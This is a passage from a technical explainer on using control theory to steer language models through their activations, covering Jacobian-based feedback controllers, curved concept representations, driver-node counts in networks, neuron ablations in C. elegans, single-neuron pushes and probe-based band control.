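To test for shared Jacobians, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them in pairs. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached the 0.8 mentioned earlier. For prompts about a single subject, it varied less between layers but was still only about 0.5 in the middle layers.

Even a score of 0.8 is hard to interpret, because the score compares the directions and strengths of each Jacobian's largest outputs but not the pushes that produce them. Suppose one Jacobian turns a push along (1, 0) into an output along (1, 0) and produces no output from pushes along (0, 1). Another turns a push along (0, 1) into that same output and produces none from pushes along (1, 0). Their score is 1, even though they respond to different pushes. A high score is therefore necessary for shared Jacobians but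 not sufficient.

The team also derived an upper limit on how far the steered states can stray from a reference path, and in ten test runs the states stayed within it at every layer. They had to estimate its constants from sampled runs, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for prompts unlike the samples.

The better argument for reusing Jacobians is that the controller works. At each layer, it measures the strength of a feature in the current state, compares it with a target and adds a push proportional to the gap. The Jacobians determine the direction of the push and the ratio of its size to the gap. Both stay fixed, but the size of the push depends on the state the model actually reaches.

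The team also built a *PID controller*, which combines the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. It uses the same targets and also measures the current state, but it has no Jacobians, so comparing it with the controller above can show what the Jacobians contribute. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* had already applied PID control to steering. That paper treats ordinary steering vectors as controllers that respond only to the current error, and shows that a constant disturbance can leave such controllers permanently off target. Adding the accumulated error removes the offset.

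The toxicity test used prompts that tend to lead to offensive continuations. *Perplexity* measures how improbable the output is under another language model, and higher values usually mean less fluent text.

| Model | Toxic outputs, unsteered | PID, no Jacobians | Regulator with Jacobians | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 8.95 | 12.26 |
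| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.40% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 8.96 | 22.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 6.74 | 8.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 8.30 | 9.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 8.61 | 8.83 |

The regulator cut toxic outputs to about one or two in a thousand. Fluency fell moderately in most models, but in Qwen 2.5 3B perplexity more than doubled, and the team couldn't explain why. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no model's score changed by much more than a point.

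The team tested truthfulness with questions based on common misconceptions. They multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model couldn't score well by avoiding the questions.

| Model | Truthfulness score, unsteered | PID, no Jacobians | Regulator with Jacobians | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 48.8 |
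| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 75.4 |

The two larger Qwen models gained the most in truthfulness but lost about seven points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That is a large loss for an edit meant to make a model more reliable.

The Jacobians helped in most of these comparisons, but for toxicity in Qwen 2.5 32B and truthfulness in Llama 3 8B, the two controllers differed by less than the reported variation between trials. Much of the improvement over unsteered models therefore comes from measuring the state and correcting it, which doesn't require a linear model.

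Feedback also makes a controller's success weaker evidence that its Jacobians predict well. In the earlier two-room example, an operator who assumed the wrong coupling left the second room at 0.8 degrees instead of 1. An operator who keeps reading the thermometer can correct the shortfall without learning the true coupling. Similarly, a controller with mediocre Jacobians may still reach its target.

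### Curved concepts and changing directions

Some concepts don't lie along a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B arithmetic questions about days of the week, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. The seven averages formed a ring in calendar order, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

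The team fitted a smooth curve through the ring and moved the model's activation from one day to another in small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Moving along the curve shifted probability from each day to the next in order, but moving in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbors. Near the midpoint of the line, some unrelated tokens became more likely than any day.

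This is because a straight line is a reasonable approximation to a circle only between nearby points. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Tuesday would be 0.90 from the center. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be 0.22 from the center and not close to any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two routes by measuring how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without edits. For days of the week, the total deviation was 0.93 on the straight route and 0.34 on the curved one. They found similar ratios for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. Letters and ages form open curves, so the problem also occurs with concepts that don't repeat in a cycle.

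The team then worked backward, choosing a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting path followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. This is evidence that the curve reflects how activations affect the model's outputs.

Both routes end at the same activation, so a straight edit of the right length still reaches the target day. Only edits of intermediate strength are unreliable, which matters when an operator wants a small change or increases the strength gradually. This curvature doesn't invalidate a Gramian either, because a Gramian describes which states are reachable, not what they mean. Goodfire acknowledges in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that straight edits work when the concept's representation is straight.

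Even a linear direction in a model's activations can come to represent something different during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They included prompts that declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that the classifier wouldn't just track which answer the model was about to give.

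They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. For questions on that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, answers that the classifier had placed on the factual side moved to the non-factual side, and vice versa. Results for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. Steering along a fixed direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation. A vector chosen at the start may therefore push the wrong way later, even if every edit is small enough for the model to respond almost linearly.

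A related problem arises when the model generates text, because an edit that changes one word also changes the text that the model reads before choosing the next. From then on, the Jacobians from the unedited run were computed on different text from the text the model is processing. Skifstad and colleagues ignore this when they plan, and apply the same settings again at each new token. This evidently works for toxicity, which they measured on whole continuations, but the controller only has to keep one feature near its target, not predict the words that follow.

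### Does the warning from other networks apply?

In some nonlinear networks, linear control theory has singled out the wrong components. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, studied 43 real networks of plants and the insects that pollinate them. In their nonlinear simulations, a network can collapse suddenly when the benefit that species gain from each other falls too low, and raising the benefit again doesn't restore the network. Holding one pollinator's population fixed can make recovery possible, and Jiang and Lai ranked pollinators by how early the network recovered with each one held fixed.

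Jiang and Lai then kept the same connections but replaced the population equations with linear ones. Control theory gives the smallest number of species that must receive outside inputs to make such a system controllable, but many different sets of that size can work, about a trillion in one network. To rank species in the linear model, they sampled 1,000 of these sets and counted how often each species appeared.

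In most of the networks, nodes that were high in one ranking tended to be low in the other. Well-connected pollinators were best at restoring the nonlinear system, while poorly connected species appeared most often in the linear sets. In part of a yeast gene network, several genes that couldn't restore activity at all appeared in more than 80 percent of the sets.

This is a serious warning about inferring control from a wiring diagram, but much of it doesn't apply to the transformer studies. Jiang and Lai imposed linear equations on the connections. Researchers studying a transformer compute its Jacobians from the nonlinear model itself and can check the Jacobians' predictions against that model.

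The two rankings also measure different things, recovery from a collapse and control of every possible state, so they could disagree even if the network really were linear. Linear models don't always favor poorly connected nodes. In the 2015 linear brain model, the best-connected regions had the highest average controllability.

The warning does apply to large edits. Recovery from a collapse takes a system far from where it started, and *Leveraging network structure in nonlinear control* notes that methods based on linearization usually treat the inputs as small disturbances. An edit that takes a language model from firm refusal to full compliance may be just as far outside the linear range. The warning also applies to ranking a model's neurons by their connections alone, without measuring the effect of changing their activations.

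### Uses of the linear model

The evidence is much better for some uses than for others.

| Use | Support | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking layers by the effect of a small push | Strong in GPT-2-large, moderate in the smaller GPT-2 models | Nettasinghe and Joseph checked the rankings in the full models, using a linear readout |
| Dividing a push among layers to save energy | Good in GPT-2-large | The overall strength still has to be set in the full model |
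| Predicting how much a small edit changes next-token probabilities | Good in 11 models | Picozzi's measurements cover small edits only |
| Designing a feedback controller for use on many prompts | Good for toxicity and truthfulness | Skifstad and colleagues found costs in fluency or knowledge, and feedback without Jacobians sometimes did as well |
| Setting a curved concept to an intermediate value | Poor with straight edits | Wurgaft and colleagues got more natural outputs by following the curve |
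| Predicting the effect of a large edit | Poor | Normalization, thresholds and ceilings all break proportionality |
| Predicting the wording of a long answer | None | Each changed token changes the text that the Jacobians should describe |
| Showing that no edit can produce a behavior | None without further tests | A route that is closed to small pushes may open to larger ones |

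## Driver nodes and control through a few neurons

Computing a Gramian requires knowing the strength of every connection, but researchers often know only which parts of a network are connected. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) showed how to calculate from the wiring alone the smallest number of separate inputs that can make a network controllable. The nodes that receive these inputs are called *driver nodes*. The method relies on structural controllability, so its answer holds for almost every choice of connection strengths.

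### Counting drivers from the wiring

The method finds a *maximum matching*, the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. A node is matched if a link in this set points to it, and every unmatched node needs its own input. If the network has N nodes and the matching has M links, the number of driver nodes is N − M, or 1 if every node is matched.

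```
1 → 2 → 4 → 5
    ↓
    3
```

In this network, the links 1→2, 2→4 and 4→5 form a maximum matching. The link 2→3 can't join them because it starts at the same node as 2→4. Nodes 2, 4 and 5 are matched, so the drivers are nodes 1 and 3. Swapping 2→4 for 2→3 gives another maximum matching, with nodes 1 and 4 as the drivers. The number of drivers is fixed, but there can be several ways to choose them.

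An input at node 1 alone cannot control the whole network because nodes 3 and 4 both copy node 2. If the two links have equal weights and the network starts from rest, nodes 3 and 4 have the same value at every step. Node 5 can take a different value from node 4 because it receives node 4's value one step late, and the operator can change the input in between.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. They also rewired each network in two ways, once keeping every node's number of incoming and outgoing links and once keeping only the total number of links in the network.

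| Network | Nodes | Links | Drivers | Drivers, rewired with each node's link counts kept | Drivers, rewired fully at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 4,441 | 12,873 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 8.3% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 5,855 | 32.5% | 28.7% | 39.6% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 2,345 | 16.5% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Members of a consulting firm | 46 | 879 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
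| Members of a manufacturing company | 77 | 2,228 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The number of links at each node explains most of the differences. A node can be the start of only one link in a matching, so a hub gene that regulates 200 others can match only one of them, and a gene that regulates nothing can't match any. A network with a few hubs and many dead ends therefore needs many drivers, and the drivers tend not to be the hubs. In a dense network with evenly spread links, almost every node can be matched. For random networks with many links, the share of drivers is roughly e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per node, incoming and outgoing. This share is about 0.7 percent at k = 10 and 0.005 percent at k = 20.

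Link counts don't fully explain the number of drivers, though. *A distance constrained synaptic plasticity model of C. elegans neuronal network* (Badhwar and Bagler, 2016) found 34 drivers among 277 neurons, using a slightly different map of the worm's wiring. Rewiring that kept each neuron's link counts gave about 22 drivers, and fully random wiring gave almost none.

*Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, an early comment on the 2011 paper, objected that biologists can turn one type of cell into another with few inputs, which seems to contradict the need to control about 80 percent of genes in gene networks. But changing a cell's type means reaching one particular state, while the 80 percent figure is for reaching every possible state. Liu and Barabási note that control within a restricted part of the state space takes fewer drivers.

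### When nodes have dynamics of their own

A more damaging objection is that the 2011 datasets left out each node's effect on itself. Proteins degrade and neurons return to a baseline, so a node's current activity affects its later activity. The equations represent this as a link from the node to itself. In *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012) showed that when every node has a self-link, the network needs only one input, because no two self-links share a start or an end and together they match every node.

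In the network above, adding a self-link to node 3 reduces the number of driver nodes from two to one. Node 3 then retains some of its earlier activity while node 4 holds only the latest signal, so one sequence of inputs can set them to different values.

In their proof, Cowan and colleagues connect one input to every node, remove all the links between nodes and give every self-link a different strength. A two-room example shows why the strengths must differ. Suppose both rooms start at 0, one heater warms them equally and no air flows between them. If both keep 0.9 of their warmth at each step, their temperatures are always equal. If one keeps 0.9 and the other 0.5, inputs of 2.5 and then −1.25 leave the first at 1 and the second at 0, at an energy of 7.8. If they keep 0.9 and 0.89, the system still passes the rank test, but reaching the same temperatures takes inputs of 100 and then −89,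 at an energy of 17,921.

"One input" here means one signal, which may enter many nodes at once. Liu and Barabási call the nodes that a signal enters *actuators*. In the proof, there is one driver and every node is an actuator. Similarly, a single number sets a steering vector's strength, but the vector changes thousands of coordinates.

Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that real networks can be controlled with one input "neither reasonable nor practical", and use it to show how much a driver count depends on a modeling choice. The 2011 mathematics is correct, and leaving out self-links can be reasonable over times too short for the nodes' own dynamics to matter. But they argue that it's more useful to ask which states are almost uncontrollable, and recommend using the Gramian to find them. They also point out that one input may bring a system to any state, but holding several measurements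 at chosen values takes at least as many inputs as measurements.

*Intrinsic dynamics induce global symmetry in network controllability* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2015), which shares two authors with the 2011 paper, studied the effect of different node dynamics. Nonlinear dynamics cause further errors. *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (Gates and Rocha, 2016) tested wiring-only methods on models of gene regulation in fruit flies, yeast and a flowering plant. The methods sometimes gave too many control nodes and sometimes too few.

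### Removing neurons from a worm

The best experimental test of these ideas used *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long that crawls away when something gently touches its body. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) treated the touch-sensing neurons as inputs and the worm's 95 muscles as outputs. They calculated how many muscles the touch neurons could control independently through the 279 neurons in the worm's wiring map. They were testing output controllability, so the states of the other neurons didn't matter.

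In the intact worm, the count was 89 of 95. The team then removed 103 classes of neurons from the model, one at a time. Most removals didn't change the count, but removing any of nine classes lowered it. Biologists already knew that eight of these classes mattered for movement, including the seven main classes of motor neurons. The ninth was PDB, a single neuron that nobody had linked to movement.

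The prediction for PDB comes from a bottleneck: signals reach one group of seven muscles through only five motor neurons, including PDB, so the worm can control five of those muscles independently. Without PDB, signals still reach all seven muscles, but through only four neurons, so the worm can control only four independently. Checking only whether each muscle was still connected would not have revealed this loss of control.

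The six DD motor neurons have similar connections, but in the model only three of them, DD04 to DD06, seemed to matter individually. In the rear of the body, 13 motor neurons serve 15 muscles, so losing one neuron means one fewer muscle can be controlled independently. Elsewhere, 27 neurons serve 16 muscles, and any 26 of them are enough to control all 16 independently.

The team tested both predictions by destroying single neurons with a laser and tracking how the worms moved. Control worms went through the same procedure without losing a neuron.

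| Neuron removed | Worms, with controls in brackets | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 43 (35) | Impaired movement | 63.8% of deep turns toward the belly, against 81.9% in controls |
| DD02 | 52 (58) | No effect | No significant difference |
| DD03 | 21 (23) | No effect | No significant difference |
| DD04 | 18 (23) | Impaired movement | Less tail movement when crawling forward |
| DD05 | 48 (58) | Impaired movement | Less tail movement when crawling forward |

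The change in turning after the loss of PDB is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0005), but some effect on movement is not very surprising because PDB connects directly to two muscles. The DD results are better evidence for the theory, because similar-looking neurons had different effects and the model predicted which ones would affect movement. However, these results cover only four neurons, and someone who knew that two would matter would have a one in six chance of guessing the right pair.

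The defects were subtle, as the theory predicts. Towlson, Vértes and colleagues (2018), in *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework*, explain that losing control of a muscle means that it can no longer move independently of certain others, not that it stops working. The calculation shows only that the worm loses some fine control without a particular neuron, not what that neuron does. They add that the 2017 model may overstate controllability because it treated each electrical junction between neurons as two one-way links.

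Self-links are a problem here too. If every neuron and muscle had its own independent rate of decay, one signal could in theory control every muscle it reached, and losing PDB wouldn't change the number of muscles it could control. The bottlenecks lower that number only if the model ignores these rates or makes them equal. The successful predictions suggest that bottlenecks still matter in a real worm, perhaps because its signals are too weak and brief to control muscles through small differences in decay.

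### Counting directions in a transformer

Counting driver nodes from a transformer's wiring is almost uninformative, because the count is one whether the model is trained or has random weights. A layer's weight matrices let nearly every coordinate of the residual stream affect every other, so a maximum matching includes every coordinate. The residual connection also gives a count of one, because it carries each coordinate forward to the next layer and so acts as a self-link.

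But the residual connection doesn't make the stream easier to control. Its self-links all have a strength of exactly 1, while the proof of one-input control requires their strengths to differ. A push along one direction can spread into others only through what the layers add to the stream.

A transformer also has few steps in which to spread an input's effect. The rank test for networks in *Control of Dynamics in Brain Networks* (Tang and Bassett, 2018) usually uses at least as many steps as there are nodes. With one input, each step adds one column to the controllability matrix, so full control of a state of 4,096 numbers takes at least 4,096 steps. Llama 3.1 8B has a state of that size but only 32 layers.

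This gives a limit that depends on neither the wiring nor the weights. Suppose the state has d numbers, the model has L layers and an editor may push along m fixed directions at each layer. In the linear model, each direction at each layer adds at most one reachable dimension, so the editor can cover at most mL. To reach every state in a single pass, the editor needs

mL ≥ d, or m ≥ d/L

For Llama 3.1 8B, this is 4,096/32 = 128 directions per layer. For GPT-2-large, with 1,280 numbers and 36 layers, it is 36.

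Unlike most results from the linear model, the limit also holds for large edits. An editor with one direction per layer has only 32 strengths to adjust in Llama. Nonlinear layers can bend the set of reachable states into a curved surface, but 32 numbers can't produce a surface of more than 32 dimensions. Feedback doesn't raise the limit, because it only changes how the editor chooses the 32 numbers. Having enough directions doesn't guarantee control, since the layers may turn different pushes into the same final direction.

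Controlling a single readout may require only one adjustable strength, so the limit doesn't settle whether an editor can control a behavior through just one neuron.

### How hard to push one neuron

The neurons in a transformer are the intermediate values that a layer's feed-forward part computes. Each one adds its own fixed vector v to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Raising a neuron's activation by t therefore adds tv to the stream in most models, just as steering with v would. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studies how large t must be to change what a model does and how large it can get before the output collapses. (This is Hongliang Liu, not the Yang-Yu Liu of the 2011 paper.)

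Because normalization removes most of the effect of length, Liu measures a push by how far it turns the stream toward v. Let g be the length of the push divided by the length of the stream. If v is at right angles to the stream, the two form the short sides of a right triangle, and the angle θ between the new stream and v satisfies

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

In six models, the measured values matched this formula to two decimal places. The value of cos θ is 0 with no push and 0.71 when the push and the stream are equal in length, and it approaches 1 as the push grows.

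The clearest example is a neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Liu gave the model sums such as "a+b=", with numbers in place of a and b, pushed its activations along the neuron's vector, and checked the answers exactly. Solving the formula for g gives g = cos θ / √(1 − cos²θ), which converts the thresholds into push sizes.

| cos θ | Length of push relative to stream (g) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | Below 0.31 | The model adds |
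| 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.31 to 1.13 | The model multiplies |
| 0.75 to 0.84 | 1.13 to 1.55 | Output starts to break down |
| Above 0.84 | Above 1.55 | Collapse |

The push that causes collapse is about five times as strong as the one that first causes multiplication. A researcher who tried only one strength could conclude that the neuron does nothing or that it only damages the model. The same push produces the right product for different numbers, so the neuron doesn't do the multiplication itself. It apparently switches the model to a procedure the model already has, which is why one direction can have such a specific effect even though the editor controls almost none of the state.

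Pushing one neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switched the output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts, even when they included an instruction to answer only in English. For cos θ between 0.30 and 0.70, the switch came at the first new token. Weaker pushes took longer to work. At 0.20 the delay was 96 tokens, and below about 0.18 there was no switch. The arithmetic neuron never changed an answer within the first six tokens at any strength, and the product first appeared by the eighth. A neuron can therefore seem to have no control over a behavior if a researcher observes too few tokens.

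As a control, Liu pushed ten random neurons from the same layer in each case, with pushes matched for size. None caused the switch, and the model kept producing correct sums or fluent English. These results are strong evidence that the two neurons have specific effects, but they provide little information about how many other behaviors have such a neuron.

### Predicting the limits in advance

Liu also tried to predict the range of usable pushes before making any. Liu predicts the point of collapse from the model's weights and one ordinary run, with a correction for the model family. In five Qwen and Llama models, pushing random neurons caused collapse when the push was on average 1.37 to 1.65 times as long as the stream. In Gemma 3 4B, collapse occurred at 0.31 times the stream's length, which is about where the arithmetic neuron in Llama starts to work. The point at which a behavior changes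 is harder to predict, and Liu estimates it from measurements of similar behaviors.

The test used 15 new neurons related to safety behaviors. Liu recorded two predictions for each: the value of cos θ at which the output would collapse, and whether any push would change the behavior before then. The first prediction was off by 0.14 on average, or about 0.07 for neurons outside the last fifth of the layers. The second was right for 11 neurons, but always predicting "controllable" would have been right for ten. One extra correct answer is no real evidence that the method can identify controllable neurons, and Liu treats the collapse prediction as the main result.

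Even that prediction is less precise than it looks, because cos θ changes slowly when the push is large. Around a collapse point of 0.84, an error of 0.14 in either direction covers pushes from about 1 to 5 times the length of the stream, and an error of 0.07 covers pushes from 1.2 to 2.2 times. A prediction with an error of 0.07 is useful for choosing which strengths to try, but one with an error of 0.14 isn't much help.

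### Why gradients miss some neurons

Testing every neuron at many strengths takes a lot of compute, so researchers often rank neurons by gradient, which is the change in a score per unit of a tiny push to the neuron. The arithmetic neuron ranked last in a pool of 61 by this measure, and the language neuron was in the bottom few percent of its ranking.

A gradient can miss such neurons because it measures only the effect of very small pushes. Suppose one neuron raises a score by s when the push has size s, and another raises it by 4s². The first has 25 times the effect of the second at s = 0.01, but only half the effect at s = 0.5. The second neuron's gradient at s = 0 is 0, so a ranking by gradient would put it last. Liu proposes that neurons like these push the stream at nearly right angles to the direction that the score measures, and that later layers turn a large enough push into a change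 of behavior.

The choice of score is another likely reason the gradient misses the arithmetic neuron. The gradient measures an effect on the next token, but the product appears several tokens later, so even an exact measurement of the effect on the next token could miss the switch. The language neuron is a better example of the gradient's limits, because its gradient is small even though its effect can appear at the first token.

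Selecting neurons by gradient can also pick the wrong ones. If one neuron's vector is twice as long as another's in the same direction, its gradient per unit of activation is twice as large. But it also causes collapse at half the activation, so it can't change the behavior any more than the other neuron can. Measuring each push relative to the length of the residual stream removes this bias, but it doesn't help when the gradient is near zero.

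Ranking neurons by curvature instead is unreliable. Curvature put the arithmetic neuron first in the pool of 61, but when Liu used it to search 200 neurons, the high-curvature ones had no effect on behavior. A more useful approach is to run the model on contrasting prompts, find the neurons whose activations differ most, and then push those neurons at several strengths. Liu's criticism applies only to next-token gradients computed before any push. Methods that average gradients along a larger push, or compute them over a whole response, may do better.

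A linear Gramian has the same weakness when the output is a single score. For one neuron, the gain in the energy formula is the gradient. The neuron with the 4s² curve has zero gradient at s = 0, so the formula gives it an infinite energy, although a push of 0.5 raises its score by 1. A ranking based on these energies can be right about small pushes and still put a neuron that controls the behavior at the bottom.

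Nettasinghe and Joseph measure gains from opposite pushes, which doesn't reveal such a neuron either. On the 4s² curve, both pushes raise the score equally, so the measured gain is zero whatever the size of the push. A researcher looking for one should therefore record the effect of each direction separately, use pushes up to the point of collapse, and let the model write enough text for the behavior to appear.

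## From reachable states to reachable behaviors

Someone who can add any vector after the last layer can produce any final state, but users of a language model care about its text. To judge control over text, we need to define behavior in terms of whole answers. Let h be a readout that scores every possible answer, for example by its length or by a classifier's estimate of its formality. A *behavior* is the set of answers whose score meets a stated condition. "Writing formally" could be the set of answers with a formality score above 0.8, and "writing Spanish" could be the set that a language classifier labels as Spanish.

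An edit produces the behavior if the model's answer is in the set of answers that count as that behavior. If the model samples its tokens, the edit has to raise the combined probability of the set above a threshold. Many experiments use the log-odds of a first token, which covers the special case where answers are one token long.

### States, probe scores and texts

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read some property of the text from a model's activations. An edit to the activations can change a probe's score without changing the text, or change the text without changing the score. Suppose a model's state has two numbers that are always equal in ordinary runs, and later layers use only the second to choose a language. A probe that reads the first number predicts the language perfectly in those runs. Adding 5 to the first number raises the probe's score by 5, but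 the language stays the same. The language can change if the 5 is added to the second number instead, and the probe's score won't move. A probe's high accuracy on ordinary runs therefore doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads.

Reaching a chosen final state doesn't guarantee a behavior either, because that state determines only the next token's probabilities. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) points out that predicting the next n tokens requires considering the states of the whole prompt. If someone replaces the final vector in an English run with the one from a Spanish prompt, the next word may be "Hola". But the model also attends to the English prompt when it generates the word after that, so it may well go back to English.

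The same paper divides the possible states into regions by the continuation each state would produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵ possible continuations of one token and 10⁵⁰ of ten tokens. The regions shrink exponentially as the continuation gets longer, and the paper concludes that at some length they become too small for a transformer to reach. This limits what an editor can determine with a single edit at the start, but not with a new edit at every token.

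### Keeping a feature within a band

Researchers have the most exact control over probe scores. When a probe's score leaves the chosen band, the controller that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe makes the smallest edit that returns it to the nearest edge. For a linear probe with weights w, a state x and an edge at b, that edit is

u = (b − w′x) w/|w|²

For example, let w be (3, 4) and x be (2, 1), and let the band run from 0 to 5. The score is 10, so the edit is (5 − 10)(3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The new state is (1.4, 0.2), which scores exactly 5. Skifstad and colleagues prove that the same edit is the smallest possible when the target is a single value. The controller solves this problem separately at each layer, so it doesn't account for how an early edit will affect a later one.

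Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) introduced the method in *LiSeCo* and tested it on toxicity, sentiment and switching from English to Spanish, in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They edited every layer after the eighth and tried bands 0.02 wide, centered from 0.01 to 0.99. The probe scores landed in the band every time. Because the formula is found by solving an equation for the probe's score, this result confirms that the code works but is not evidence about the text.

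The text followed the probes only loosely. The share of toxic or negative answers fell steadily as the band moved down, but it didn't match the band, and some of these answers remained even at the most extreme bands. Only the switch of language covered the whole range. More accurate probes didn't always give better control. The best probes were about 90 percent accurate for toxicity and a little over 80 percent for sentiment, yet the controller could move sentiment over a wider range.

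Cheng and Amo Alonso also give conditions under which controlling the score would guarantee control of the text. The main one is that the probe must be right at every state the model can reach, including edited states and states from unfamiliar prompts. They tested unfamiliar prompts by applying the Spanish controller to English texts unlike the probes' training data. The table gives the average probability that the output was Spanish, according to a language classifier.

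| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament debates | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Gemma often failed by writing in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. These answers would have counted as successes if the target behavior had been "not writing English". For toxicity and sentiment, the classifiers that scored the answers had also labeled the probes' training data. The results therefore show that the edits produced answers that those classifiers labeled as intended, but human readers might judge some of them differently.

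Amo Alonso and Pavone's main example of controlling text is the sentiment result from *LiSeCo*, in which Llama's answers became less negative while staying about as natural as before. This result adds evidence that band control reduces fluency only slightly, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the text. They also report that the same kind of controller slowed down a simulated robot without lowering its success rate.

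### A token that no state can put first

Full control of the final state doesn't even guarantee full control of the next token. Each token has an output vector, which is its row in the unembedding matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final state. Take a vocabulary of four tokens with these output vectors:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (0, 1)
- C: (−1, −1)
- D: (0.1, 0.1)

For a final state (x, y), the logits of A, B, C and D are x, y, −x − y and 0.1x + 0.1y. D's vector equals 11/30 of A's plus 11/30 of B's plus 8/30 of C's. These weights add up to 1, so D's logit is a weighted average of the other three. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so D's logit can tie for the highest, at (0, 0), but can never be higher than all the others. Even the state (10, 10), which points the same way as D's vector, gives D a logit of 2, against 10 for both A and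 B.

In general, a token can never be the top choice if its vector lies inside the *convex hull* of the other tokens' vectors. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, which for A, B and C is a triangle.

The model may still produce such a token if it samples. At a final state of about (0.106, 0.106), D has a probability of 25.2 percent, against 27.4 percent each for A and B, so a model that samples would write D about a quarter of the time. A model that always picks the most probable token will never write D. Whether an output is reachable therefore depends partly on how the model picks tokens.

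Some models also add a fixed bias to each logit, which can let a token come first when it otherwise never could. With a bias of 1, D comes first at (0, 0) and at (1, 1), but not at (10, 10), where its logit is 3 and another token's is 10. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, note that the size of the final state then matters too, because the network may never produce a state in the region where a token comes first.

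They searched 150 public models for tokens that could never rank first. For most tokens, a fast search found an internal state in which the token ranks first, and linear programming, an exact method, settled the rest. Thirteen models, all translation systems, had tokens that could never rank first. None of the seven language models did. The affected tokens were rare and mostly noise, so the researchers don't expect them to harm translations.

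These counts come from 2022, and the researchers chose models whose output vectors have 256 to 1,024 numbers. Llama 3.1 8B's have 4,096, and a point is generally harder to surround when it can stick out in more directions. So this limit, though exact, probably matters little in practice. Restrictions on the allowed edits rule out far more.

### The editor who dictates every token

Suppose an editor rewrites the final state before every token, each time choosing a state that ranks the editor's preferred token first. Apart from rare tokens like D, the editor can make the model write anything. A small model could print a proof it would never have produced on its own, or a poem in a language missing from its training data. But a transformer with random weights would print the same text under the same treatment, so the ability comes from the editor rather than the model.

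Limiting the energy of the edits doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model gives both answers almost the same probability on each of 100 yes-or-no questions, so that an edit of length 0.01 is enough to switch its answer to any of them. An editor who knows the correct answers can give the model a perfect score with a total energy of 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. The intervention is negligible by that measure, even though the editor supplied all the knowledge.

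A fair test of control therefore has to limit the *information* in the edits as well as their energy. An editor who chooses among k possible edits supplies at most log₂ k bits. Setting the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions one by one takes 100 bits. An editor who must use one of 16 strengths for the whole test supplies only 4 bits, far too few to carry the answers. If the model's score rises from 50 to 90 with that edit, nearly all the knowledge must have been in the model already.

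By the same reasoning, specifying any 100-token text from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 1,660 bits. It takes far fewer if the unedited model already has some chance of producing the text. An answer with a probability of one in a million, for example, takes about 20 bits.

A steering vector can also carry information. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold 65,536 bits, enough to store the answers to a large test. Researchers can guard against stored answers by building the vector on one set of questions and evaluating it on another. Liu's arithmetic neuron passes this kind of check, because the same change to its activation makes the model multiply whatever numbers the prompt contains.

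Feedback controllers are acceptable too, even though they compute a new edit at every token. A band controller follows a rule fixed in advance and responds only to the model's own state. But a controller that used an answer key would add new information with every question, however small its edits.

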